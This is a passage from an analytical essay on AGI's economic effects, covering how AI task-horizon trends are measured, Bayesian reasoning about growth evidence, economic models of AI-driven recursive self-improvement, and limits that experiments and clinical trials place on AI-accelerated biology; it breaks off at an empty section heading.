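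The measured trend also depends on which tasks are in the test. When METR expanded its task collection in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, although the models had not changed (METR, 2026). The estimated doubling time since 2024 shortened from 109 days to 89. These are modest corrections among similar software tasks, so a collection that included management, teaching and negotiation could give a very different trend.

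### What the definition rules out

By definition, an AGI can't be much less reliable than a skilled person, forget what it learned last month, or have worse judgement. Its abilities can still be uneven, as long as none of them falls below the human level. It could be far better than anyone at mathematics and only competent at running a meeting.

An AGI could meet the definition and still be slowed by some of the things that slow chatbots. It might be expensive to run. It would need permission to prescribe drugs, and a firm that keeps poor records would have to tell it a great deal before it could help. Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation applies to AGI better than the others do.

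Both sides of the debate sometimes change what they mean by AGI mid-argument. Enthusiasts credit AGI with chatbots' test scores. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, Greg Brockman of OpenAI said that people may look back on "this model" as the moment AGI arrived, and OpenAI advertised its score of 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. The model scored 62.7 per cent on the standard set-up, and the higher score relied on software that OpenAI had designed to help it manage the task. The ARC Prize Foundation says that even a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, because closed puzzles with fixed rules don't capture the open-ended real world. If "AGI" means Astra, forecasts about a system that can do all intellectual work don't apply to it.

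Sceptics make the opposite mistake when they say AGI won't raise growth because AI invents sources or loses track of long projects. A system that makes these errors more often than a skilled person isn't AGI. The faults may be very hard to remove, and AGI may therefore arrive late, but this doesn't show that it would have little economic effect once it exists. People can consistently attribute such faults to AGI only if they count today's models as AGI, as Chen and colleagues do. They must then also accept the small economic effect of these models so far as evidence about AGI.

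### How much the lack of growth should count

The two sides also look at different evidence. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania counts himself among those who think AI is a normal technology. He says they prefer market indicators, while their opponents listen to people in the industry. One of his critics relies instead on the rapid rise in measured capabilities. A rough calculation can show how far the economic evidence should move someone who is undecided.

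Take two views. On the fast-growth view, AGI would make the economy grow several times faster soon after it arrives. On the sceptical view, it would not. Someone starts out thinking each is 50 per cent likely, then learns that chatbots have added little to growth so far. Suppose this had a 95 per cent chance of happening if the sceptical view is true. It was also quite likely on the fast-growth view, say 80 per cent, because chatbots aren't AGI and firms have had them for only four years. By Bayes' rule, belief in fast growth should fall to

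(0.5 × 0.80) / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.46

or 46 per cent. All of these percentages are invented, but the result shows why the evidence is weak: both views predicted roughly the same thing. Someone who thinks chatbots tell us nothing about AGI would use the same percentage for both views and stay at exactly 50.

The 80 per cent figure is the most open to dispute. It doesn't suit someone who confidently predicted in 2022 that chatbots would raise growth by now. If so little growth had only a 30 per cent chance under their version of the fast-growth view, belief in that version should fall to 24 per cent.

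Other observations would tell the two views apart much better. The table starts from 50 per cent each time, again with invented numbers.

| Observation | Chance if fast-growth view is true | Chance if sceptical view is true | Belief in fast growth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots have added little to growth so far | 80% | 95% | 46% |
| Firms use AGI widely for five years, and growth stays near 2% | 5% | 70% | 7% |
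| Output per hour rises 10% a year for three years in several unrelated industries that rely on agents | 40% | 5% | 89% |

Five years of widespread AGI without faster growth would come close to refuting the fast-growth view, but nobody can observe this until AGI exists. Evidence for the view could come earlier, from rapid gains in several unrelated industries, such as law, logistics and drug development, because agents might become good enough for much of the work there before they can do everything. A boom in software alone would be weaker evidence, because a sceptic can easily accept one where computers can check so much of the work. If such a boom had a 30 per cent chance under the sceptical view and a 40 per cent chance under the fast-growth view, seeing it would raise belief in fast growth from 50 per cent to only 57 per cent.

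## Whether AI that does AI research would keep accelerating

Chatbots' limits could disappear quickly if AI became good enough at AI research to remove them. If a laboratory halved the computing power needed to train and run its models, it could train a more capable model on the same computers or run twice as many copies of the old one. Either should help it find the next improvement sooner.

This feedback loop already works on a small scale. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, give the example of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that cut the training time of language models by 1 per cent by discovering better algorithms. But one speed-up doesn't necessarily lead to another. If AI doubles a laboratory's pace and the gains stop there, progress continues at twice the old pace. In a self-sustaining acceleration, progress keeps getting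 faster even if the number of people, the supply of chips and all other outside inputs stay fixed.

### The research equation

Most models of the loop start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for technology in general. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord sets it out for AI (Ord, 2026, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*):

new ideas per year = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here L is the number of researchers and δ measures how productive each one is. A is the stock of ideas, which for AI usually means how efficiently its algorithms use computers.

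The number λ, which is at most one, accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.8, twice as many researchers produce only about 1.74 times as many new ideas, because some of them do the same work. The number β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.6, the percentage growth rate of a laboratory's stock of ideas falls by about a third when that stock doubles. With a fixed number of human researchers, growth therefore always keeps slowing.

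AI researchers change this because their number grows as algorithms improve. If AI can do research as well as a person, and each copy needs half as much computing power as before, the same computers can run twice as many researchers. L is then C × A, where C is the computing power, and the equation becomes

new ideas per year = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, the percentage growth of A is proportional to A^(λ−β), so progress accelerates if λ is greater than β and slows if λ is smaller. The table shows how long successive doublings of efficiency take if the first one takes 12 months.

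| Case | λ | β | Second doubling | Third doubling | Tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fading | 0.6 | 0.8 | 13.8 months | 15.8 months | 41.8 months |
| Steady | 0.7 | 0.7 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Accelerating | 0.8 | 0.6 | 10.4 months | 9.1 months | 3.4 months |

Changing each number by only 0.1 turns steady progress into one of the other two cases. Ord warns that measurements of AI are rough, so if the true values are near the border, it will be extremely hard to tell which side they are on.

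### Thorstad's case against an explosion

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues against the claim that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He thinks advocates of such an intelligence explosion have nowhere near enough evidence. An AI could outdo its developers long before reaching that level.

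Thorstad's central argument is that research gets harder as it goes on, much as fishing in a pond does once people have caught the easy fish. Research in many fields outside AI has become less productive in this way. He doesn't think AIs doing research would escape the problem, because the easy discoveries would be gone no matter who was looking. Even a small decline would matter over many rounds of self-improvement. If research became 5 per cent less productive each round, it would lose about 92 per cent of its productivity in 50 rounds.

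The best reply is that the research equation already includes this decline, as β, and still allows acceleration. Thorstad notes that his claim is about what a fixed amount of research effort produces, but in the loop the effort grows. A fishing company can catch more fish every year from a lake where each fish is harder to catch, as long as sales pay for enough new boats. Falling productivity therefore makes acceleration harder, but prevents it only if research effort doesn't grow fast enough to more than offset the decline.

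Thorstad also argues that computers have improved exponentially while their performance, as measured for example by the Elo ratings of chess programs, has improved only linearly. Ord's paper has a good answer to this, which is that Elo is a logarithmic scale. Every 400 points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten, so a program whose rating rises steadily has exponentially rising odds against a fixed opponent. Whether chess programs have improved exponentially therefore depends partly on which scale one prefers, and the same is true of intelligence.

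Thorstad is more convincing about how long rapid growth can last. A well-known model from 1960 closely fitted the history of world population and implied an infinite population by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the United Nations projection he cites levels off at around 11 billion. He similarly criticises Chalmers's proportionality thesis because its main support is a single example from the early days of computing. Ord agrees that no measurement over a limited period can show that growth will continue to infinity.

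### Three elasticities

To find out whether the loop is strong enough, one can follow a gain once around it and see whether it comes back larger. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, do this with three elasticities:

- the return to research, which is the percentage rise in algorithmic efficiency that eventually follows from 1 per cent more research effort;
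- the response of research effort to more capable AI;
- the response of AI capability to more efficient algorithms.

Acceleration sustains itself if the product of the three is greater than one. (The return to research is λ/β in the research equation. If a doubling of efficiency simply doubles the number of AI researchers, the other two multiply to one, and the condition is again that λ is greater than β.)

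Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the staff and computing power that went into research (ln 3 / ln 3 = 1).

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. From models trained with different amounts of computing power, they estimate the response of capability to algorithms at about 6.5, so making algorithms 1 per cent more efficient adds about 0.065 points to the ECI score. They assume that a better algorithm raises capability as much as the computing power it saves would.

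Almost nobody has measured how research effort responds to capability, but the response needed for progress to keep accelerating can be calculated. Since 1 / (1 × 6.5) is about 0.15, each extra ECI point would have to make research about 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching to it raised the company's research productivity by 15 per cent.

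For a rough comparison, Cunningham and colleagues look back to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any gain from AI coding tools. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more. In a survey that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview, its staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. If the whole fourfold gain came over those 16 points, the gain per point is

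ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.087

or about 9 per cent. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, productivity would have had to rise about twelvefold.

Even at 9 per cent per point, the loop adds a lot. Suppose a laboratory hires enough people to increase its research effort by 10 per cent. Its algorithms eventually become 10 per cent more efficient than they would otherwise have been, which adds about 0.6 ECI points and so another 5.5 per cent to research effort. The next rounds add about 3 per cent and 1.7 per cent. Because each round adds less than the last, the total gain levels off at about 24 per cent, compared with 10 per cent from hiring alone. At 15 per cent per point, every round would add another 10 per cent, so the gain would keep growing.

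Cunningham and colleagues warn that the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. It also applies only to people's work, and because research needs computing power too, the gain in research as a whole should be smaller. Both points put the loop further below the threshold.

Other uncertainties could put the loop above the threshold. The 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and the gain per point has probably been rising. If productivity rose by only half over the first ten points and then reached four times its starting level over the last six, the recent gain would be about 16 per cent per point. The return to research is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year, counting every stage of training. That would raise the return to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, which the loop would already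 exceed. Another estimate, for the main stage of training at the largest scale, is 2.5 times a year, which implies a threshold of about 18 per cent. The comparison therefore gives only a weak reason to doubt that a self-sustaining acceleration has begun.

A calculation for one company leaves out what laboratories learn from each other. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) derives a similar threshold and extends it to several laboratories. Suppose a 1 per cent gain at either of two laboratories leads to a further gain of 0.6 per cent there and 0.5 per cent at the other. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone. But if both gain 1 per cent, each gains 1.1 per cent in the next round.

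### More skills and more copies

A simple model that gives each AI a single capability score implies that if a weaker AI is worth a tenth of a stronger one, ten copies of the weaker AI would do as well as the stronger one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible, because no number of first-year computer science students would match Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models.

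Tadepalli separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much of that work it does with a given amount of computing power. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people soon take up nearly all the time. If only capability improves, the same computing power is spread over more and more tasks, so each gets less. Acceleration sustains itself only if both improve fast enough.

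Tadepalli's main estimate for efficiency is 1.07, just above the required value of one. Each doubling of total research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the factor of 2 needed to sustain the next doubling. His estimate for capability, 3.45, leaves a much larger margin. He ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs, and both conditions held in 49 per cent of them. He says this is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose. The speed of efficiency gains affects the result most. Acceleration never sustained itself in the fifth of simulations with the slowest gains, but it did in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

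The capability estimate is probably less reliable than it looks. Tadepalli assumes that an AI can do every research task up to a certain length and none beyond it. On his figures, each doubling of METR's time horizon automates about 60 per cent of the research work that people still do. But length isn't the only obstacle, since GPT-5 always failed some tasks and always completed others of similar length. If people must still do many short tasks because these need good judgement, each doubling will automate much less than 60 per cent of the remaining work.

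His result is consistent with the comparison by Cunningham and colleagues, who ask whether the loop is strong enough now, with AI doing part of the research. He asks whether it would eventually be strong enough if past trends continued and AI took over more and more tasks.

### Whether experiments are the limit

Tadepalli counts only the computing power that runs AI researchers, not the computing power they need for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only about 10 per cent of its research and development computing for the final training of models it released. Most of the rest went to experiments.

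How much this limits the loop depends on the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power. If it is above one, more thinking can largely make up for fewer experiments, for instance because researchers choose them better, but if it is below one, it can't. If a laboratory where both inputs have equal weight got 100 times as many researchers but no more computers, its research effort would rise about 30-fold with an elasticity of 2. With an elasticity of 0.5, it wouldn't quite double, and even an unlimited number of researchers could only double it.

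Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to prices between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If the laboratories responded by using far more of it per employee, the two are probably good substitutes. The estimate was 2.58, which makes a self-sustaining acceleration possible as long as ideas don't get harder to find too quickly.

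Whitfill and Wu then measured computing power by the number of experiments it could support at the size of the largest models. If a laboratory doubles its research computing but its largest model also needs twice as much, it can run no more of these experiments. Measured this way, experiments became more expensive relative to wages, and the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, adding researchers without adding experiments achieves nothing. Acceleration would then require ideas to get easier to find as knowledge grows, which they consider fairly implausible.

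Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Both come from 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no records of research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computing. That assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, and they concede that the second estimate could be badly wrong. When they calculated the price of computing differently, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is on the other side of the dividing line, though they describe the results as similar.

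The deeper disagreement is about whether small experiments reliably predict what will work in the largest models. If researchers can learn this from a model a thousandth of the size, AI could test many more ideas on the same computers. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that past algorithmic improvements helped large models more than small ones, which suggests that progress would slow if computing power stopped growing. But, as they point out, laboratories may have looked for improvements that favor large models because they expected more computing power every year, and with a fixed supply they would look for ideas that work on a small scale.

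Extra AI effort can soon stop helping, as METR found in a July 2026 test. Agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. Human contributors spend roughly $2,500 worth of labour for each 1 per cent gain in speed. The agents found their first improvements for less, but made little further progress once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. This was one task, and METR measured the agents' progress over a single run. The result fits the view that agents quickly use up the easy improvements and then need either better ideas or a new problem.

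Even an actual acceleration might be brief if AI improves only part of the process. If training a model requires two procedures that cost the same, and AI makes one of them almost free, efficiency nearly doubles and then stops rising until somebody improves the other. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt.

### How long each cycle takes

The research equation treats progress as continuous, so growth can become infinite in finite time. Cunningham and colleagues call such growth an "intelligence explosion". Real laboratories improve AI in steps, because they have to design, train and test a new model before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the generation time.

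Suppose each cycle doubles an AI's ability and takes half as long as the one before, as in Chalmers's example of ever-faster computers. If the first takes 12 months, infinitely many cycles fit into 24 months. If no cycle can take less than a month, the first four still take 22.5 months altogether, but after that ability doubles only once a month. At month 24 the AI is 32 times as capable as at the start, and a year later about 131,000 times. Ability still grows exponentially and extremely fast, but it never becomes infinite.

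Larger gains per cycle can't make capability infinite in a finite time unless the cycles also get shorter. If every cycle takes six months and the gains are 2-fold, 4-fold, 16-fold and 256-fold, the AI is 32,768 times as capable after two years, which is still finite. The cycles also have to shrink quickly enough. If they take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, the first hundred take about 5.2 years and the first ten thousand about 9.8, and the total keeps growing without limit.

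Ord thinks it highly unlikely that laboratories can cut the time the whole cycle takes to near zero. An agent can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but this alone would soon stop producing gains. A better way of training the main model takes months to develop, and a new technology for making chips can take decades. He finds it plausible that growth would speed up as AI replaced people in the cycle, then continue at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally level off.

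Burtsev argues for a similar limit on different grounds. If each gain leads to another twice as large after a six-month cycle, hiring more researchers can't make the gains double more often than every six months.

These arguments count against infinite growth much more than against rapid progress. Ord points out that a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into every year without any acceleration.

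### What the laboratories measure

Anthropic publishes an index of how far Claude has automated the company's research. Tadepalli explains that Anthropic divided its work on models into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI had automated it. By this measure, Claude led 26 per cent of the work under human supervision in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the tasks and published only totals, so outsiders can't check the ratings of particular tasks.

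Anthropic also reported that its pace of progress had not doubled in any sustained way. The two findings are consistent, because if AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and didn't help with the rest, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, AI would have to halve the time that research takes. METR's October assessment did find a doubling. METR may have measured something different, or the pace may have risen in the meantime, and Anthropic's redactions make it hard to tell.

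Even a lasting doubling wouldn't prove that the acceleration sustains itself, because the outside inputs have also been growing. Staff numbers at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and the world's supply of AI computing power has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. Burtsev adds that a loop just above the threshold would at first look like ordinary progress.

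Anthropic has also tested Claude's judgement about research by comparing its choices with those of human researchers at decision points in AI projects. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview did better than the researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025. This is some evidence that AI is starting to help choose research directions as well as write code, though Anthropic ran the test on its own product.

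OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. This figure measures effort, not results. If algorithms don't improve correspondingly faster, the return to research has fallen.

Naam looked at OpenAI's data on real research tasks in September and saw a flat trend. The October figures look better because agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour jobs had doubled since March. OpenAI made these measurements and Naam only interpreted them, so neither is an independent check. A higher success rate also doesn't show how much faster the company finds better algorithms.

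Laboratories could publish more useful figures without revealing their methods. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to report yearly spending on researchers, experiments and AI agents, and how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing. They suggest a cheap survey asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If most managers said that extra researchers alone would barely help, computing power would probably be what limits progress.

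### Faster AI research without a faster economy

For the loop to accelerate, AI only needs to get better at improving algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow capability and distinguish it from the broad capabilities that raise economic output, such as running a project or dealing with customers. Broad capabilities aren't part of the condition for algorithmic progress to accelerate, and they would accelerate too only if better algorithms kept improving them enough.

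Suppose algorithmic efficiency doubles in 12 months, then in 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and that these doublings add 8, 4, 2 and 1 points to some measure of broad capability. Broad capability would rise by two thirds of a point a month throughout. People who work on AI would see research speed up dramatically, while a firm that uses AI for sales or management would see the same steady improvement as before.

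This could happen because broad skills are harder to check automatically and may need data that nobody has collected. Ord suggests that even with unlimited computing power, current methods might not succeed at work whose quality nobody can score automatically. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term.

They admit that the line between the two is much less sharp in reality. Mathematics and most programming are also easy to check, so an acceleration could spread to them and have some effect on the economy. An AI that is good only at improving algorithms might also find an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning on the job. Every AI built with it could then pick up the skills of a particular workplace, which would make a narrow acceleration broad.

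## Whether more intelligence would solve humanity's problems

AI that thinks far better than people would help most with problems, such as unproved theorems, that people haven't solved because they lack good enough ideas. It would help less when people already know what to do but don't do it, or when they have to wait years for a result that nobody can work out in advance.

Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) is the best-known attempt to estimate the benefit of more intelligence. In it, he forecasts that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten.

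### Marginal returns to intelligence

In economics, the marginal return on an input is the extra output from adding a little more of it while keeping the other inputs unchanged. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains nothing from more pilots. Amodei proposes applying this idea to intelligence by asking how much being smarter helps with a task, and how soon.

Amodei avoids the term AGI and writes about "powerful AI", which is more capable than AGI needs to be. It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and run as millions of copies, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He lists five things that would still limit it. Cells and animals grow at their own speed. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where there are too few measurements to choose between the many theories. Some systems are chaotic, so even enormous computing power extends predictions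 only slightly. Laws and habits restrict what people will allow, and physics restricts what is possible. He expects these limits to matter most at first, and less as AI finds ways around them, such as replacing experiments on animals with experiments on cells.

His estimate for biology starts from the guess that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of all progress. He thinks powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. One reason is that the same few scientists often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck. Another is that many could have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes.

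CRISPR is weaker support than it looks, because the important clue is easy to pick out in hindsight. In the 1980s that clue was one of a great many odd features of bacteria, and an AI looking for useful ones would have had to test others that led nowhere. Scientists with one big success also get more money and better students for their next project, so repeated success isn't purely a sign of skill.

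Amodei himself doubts that AI could deliver a century of progress in one year, because some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. A project that needs eight consecutive six-month rounds of animal experiments takes four years, even with a million AIs working on it.

### What Amodei has said since

Amodei has repeated the forecast in bolder terms. In August 2026 he wrote that AI could help cure most diseases within five to ten years (The News International's *Anthropic’s CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could cure most diseases*, 2026). In November, in a video for investors before Anthropic's stock market listing, he said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness "will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade" (Financial Express' *‘Cancer, Alzheimer’s will be relics of the past’*).

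The essay was more careful. As EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) points out, its timeline depended on powerful AI arriving first, and its goals differed for the four conditions. It suggested that cancer deaths could fall by 95 per cent or more, that people could prevent Alzheimer's but perhaps not reverse existing damage, and that most mental illness was probably curable. For heart disease, it predicted only better treatment. The two timelines are compatible if powerful AI arrives within a year or two, as Amodei expects, but "relics of the past" is a much stronger claim than better treatment.

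He also accepts that AI companies "haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world", in a post quoted by the AI publication Transformer. Transformer also reported that no drug labelled as an AI discovery had reached the market. Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, calls the ten-year predictions "complete BS". He said that an evaluation of about 50 AI companies and 10,000 compounds had found no working drug that AI produced independently, according to NDTV Profit's *Cancer, Alzheimer’s To Be Cured In 10 Years?*.

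The lack of drugs is weaker evidence than it seems, because testing and approval usually take seven or eight years. Even an excellent drug that entered trials in 2021 would probably not be on sale yet.

### Harder ideas and more researchers

A tenfold rate of discovery may also be hard to sustain as researchers use up the easier ideas. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measures how quickly research productivity falls. It treats growth as the number of effective researchers multiplied by their productivity, so if the number of researchers doubles and growth stays the same, productivity must have halved.

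One of their cases is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. They count effective researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. Maintaining this rate took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s, which means each researcher's productivity halved about every ten years. For the US economy as a whole, they find that it halves about every 13 years.

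A short comment in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions this benchmark. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip adds a thousand if it started with a thousand and a billion if it started with a billion, so each researcher now adds far more transistors than before. But percentages are the right measure for a question about economic growth, because economists express growth in percentages too.

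EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* notes that countries have already added a great many researchers. Even if that only kept growth steady, adding AI researchers could still help, because enough extra effort can make up for falling productivity, as in the reply to Thorstad. The figures of Bloom and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how many researchers that takes.

Suppose past progress, rather than the passage of time, makes new ideas harder to find, so that research productivity halves with every 13 years' worth of ordinary progress. Making progress ten times as fast would then take ten times as many researchers at the start. After ten years at that pace, a century's worth of progress would have made ideas about 200 times harder to find (2^(100/13) ≈ 207), so keeping up the pace would take about 2,000 times as many researchers as today.

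Five million copies of an AI, each working at 50 times human speed, would do as much thinking as 250 million people. In a country with one million researchers, that would be enough to sustain progress at ten times the normal rate for about six years, yielding 60 years' worth of progress. This is within Amodei's range of 50 to 100 years, even though new ideas keep getting harder to find.

The calculation's weak point is that it treats an AI copy as a full researcher. Bloom and colleagues count researchers by dividing total research spending by wages, so each of their effective researchers includes a share of the laboratories, equipment and materials. Five million AI copies would come with none of these. The calculation may therefore be about right for mathematics but far too optimistic for medicine.

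### Steps that thinking cannot replace

An experiment is often necessary because nobody knows enough to predict its result, and AI can't learn from measurements that nobody has made. Transformer gives the example of a tumour that stops responding to a drug. Researchers can examine a sample of the tumour's cells, but measuring what is in a cell kills it, so they can't watch the same cell change. A culture in a dish survives longer but leaves out most of the body.

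AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, had an easier task. It learned from the Protein Data Bank, a large, tidy collection of shapes that biologists had worked out over decades, and they already had ways to check its answers. No such collection exists for cancer, which is a name for more than 200 diseases.

The economist Benjamin Jones (not Charles Jones, who wrote the research equation and worked with Bloom) has modelled how much such steps slow research down. In his model, published in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025), the gain from AI depends on the share of research tasks it can do, how well it does them, and how much the remaining tasks slow the whole process.

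In his main example, the tasks are done one after another, so the total time is the sum of the times for each task. Suppose a laboratory spends half its money on tasks AI can do and half on tasks it can't, and AI makes the first half instant and free. The laboratory saves the time those tasks took, which doubles its speed. It can also spend the saved money on doing the remaining tasks twice as fast, so research goes four times as fast, which is the limit however intelligent the AI becomes.

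Jones assumes that about a third of research spending goes on machines and other inputs besides labour. The table shows the maximum speed-up if machines became infinitely good at everything they do and also took over some of researchers' current tasks.

| Share of researchers' tasks that machines take over | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
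| 90% | 225 times |

Even the first row is a generous estimate, because it counts microscopes, particle accelerators and buildings as well as computers. If AI became infinitely good at only half of the non-labour tasks, research would go 1.44 times as fast.

A tenfold speed-up requires machines to take over slightly more than half of researchers' tasks. Beyond that point, the productivity machines need at each task falls quickly as they take over more tasks. They must become about 100 times as productive as they are now if they take over 60 per cent of tasks, but only about ten times as productive if they take over 80 per cent.

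By definition, AGI could do all of a field's intellectual work, so the main uncertainty is how much of the work is physical. Jones expects enormous gains in pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, and perhaps only modest gains in drug development and particle physics. This fits the results so far, since AI has settled famous problems in mathematics but has brought no comparable gains in medicine.

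Jones's evidence that tasks hold one another back this much is decent but indirect. He and a colleague estimated the effect for hundreds of fields from how research teams' results varied with their members, and the typical field was close to the relay race. Those estimates concern people, not machines. He adds that a computer can do a calculation for economists in a minute that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced nearly that fast.

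The model could overestimate how much AI would speed up progress, because it assumes that extra money speeds up whatever AI can't do, and more spending can't shorten a five-year trial to one year. It could also underestimate the effect, because it uses a fixed list of tasks, and a clever researcher may find a way to skip one, as Amodei hopes will happen with animal experiments.

### One drug

Drug development is an example of a process that more money can't speed up. The whole process takes 10 to 12 years, according to NDTV Profit. In his 2026 essay on policy, Amodei says that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the regulatory pipeline, and OpenAI gives an average of nearly 7.5 years for clinical trials. If the total is 12 years and trials and approval take eight, discovery and laboratory work take the other four.

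| Change | Discovery | Trials and approval | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 years | 8 years | 12 years | 1 |
| Discovery ten times faster | 0.4 | 8 | 8.4 | 1.4 times |
| Discovery instant | 0 | 8 | 8 | 1.5 times |
| Discovery ten times faster, trials and approval twice as fast | 0.4 | 4 | 4.4 | 2.7 times |
| Discovery ten times faster, trials and approval in one year | 0.4 | 1 | 1.4 | 8.6 times |

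If trials and approval keep taking eight years, a drug has to be ready for its first trial within two years to reach patients within ten. Researchers would have no time to learn from one generation of drugs before designing the next. Amodei's forecast of "less than a decade" therefore depends heavily on much shorter trials.

He does expect trials to be shorter, and in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel he guessed that they might take one year once AI designs better drugs. Amodei argues in his essay that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge numbers of patients to detect any benefit. Statistics supports him, since a trial needs only about a quarter as many patients to detect an effect twice as large. He also points out that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months.

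Ruxandra Teslo, who campaigns for faster trials, replies in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (Teslo, 2026) that Amodei confuses a drug's chance of success with the time needed to prove it works. Her best example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens the bones. Experiments on rats predict unusually well which osteoporosis drugs will work in people, and about 84 per cent of final-stage trials succeed, compared with about 58 per cent across all diseases. But a trial has to show that patients break fewer bones, and even people at high risk don't break bones often, so a trial needs 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion. Only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development.

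So many people were catching COVID-19 that a vaccine trial could show a benefit within months, so the vaccines don't refute her. Amodei's argument is strongest for diseases with quick, common outcomes and weakest for slow ones such as osteoporosis and ageing.

Researchers can sometimes avoid the wait by measuring an early sign of benefit. Bone density could be such a sign for osteoporosis, but Teslo says that the effort to get regulators to accept it took 12 years. It took that long because different companies held the data, few people wanted to pay for work that would benefit their competitors, and the approval process was long and unclear, not because of the science. AGI could have analysed the data very quickly, but someone would still have had to persuade the companies to share them.

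Some delay also comes from rules that people could change without AI. In Australia, most early trials can start once an ethics committee approves them, without separate permission from the drug regulator. People in the industry told Teslo that patients there get their first doses in about half the time it takes in the United States.

### More drugs a year

Progress depends on how many drugs are developed at once as well as on how long each one takes. A factory that needs a week to make a car can still turn out a thousand cars a day if it works on enough of them at once. Research could work similarly, and Amodei relies on this when he says that "massive parallelism" may be possible despite the unavoidable delays.

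About 10 per cent of the drugs that enter trials succeed. If companies start trials of 100 drugs a year, they eventually get ten new medicines a year. Suppose AI triples the number of promising candidates and also triples their chance of success. Companies then start 300 trials a year and eventually get 90 medicines a year, nine times as many as before. Each medicine still takes 8.4 years from the start of discovery, so patients don't see the increase until years later.

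This is the best answer to the drug example, and it brings medical output close to the tenfold rise that Amodei predicts. It helps people who are already ill much less. It also requires enough volunteers, doctors and money for three times as many trials, unless drugs with larger effects make each trial smaller. Amodei worries in his policy essay that without reform, the extra drug candidates would overload the regulators.

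Tripling the success rate may take a long time. Teslo notes that AI systems for drug development learn mostly from data on cells and animals, which are imperfect models of human patients. Better predictions require more data from people, which come from clinical trials. The first generation of AI-designed drugs might therefore fail nearly as often as today's drugs, with most of the improvement coming in the second generation.

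### Three kinds of problem

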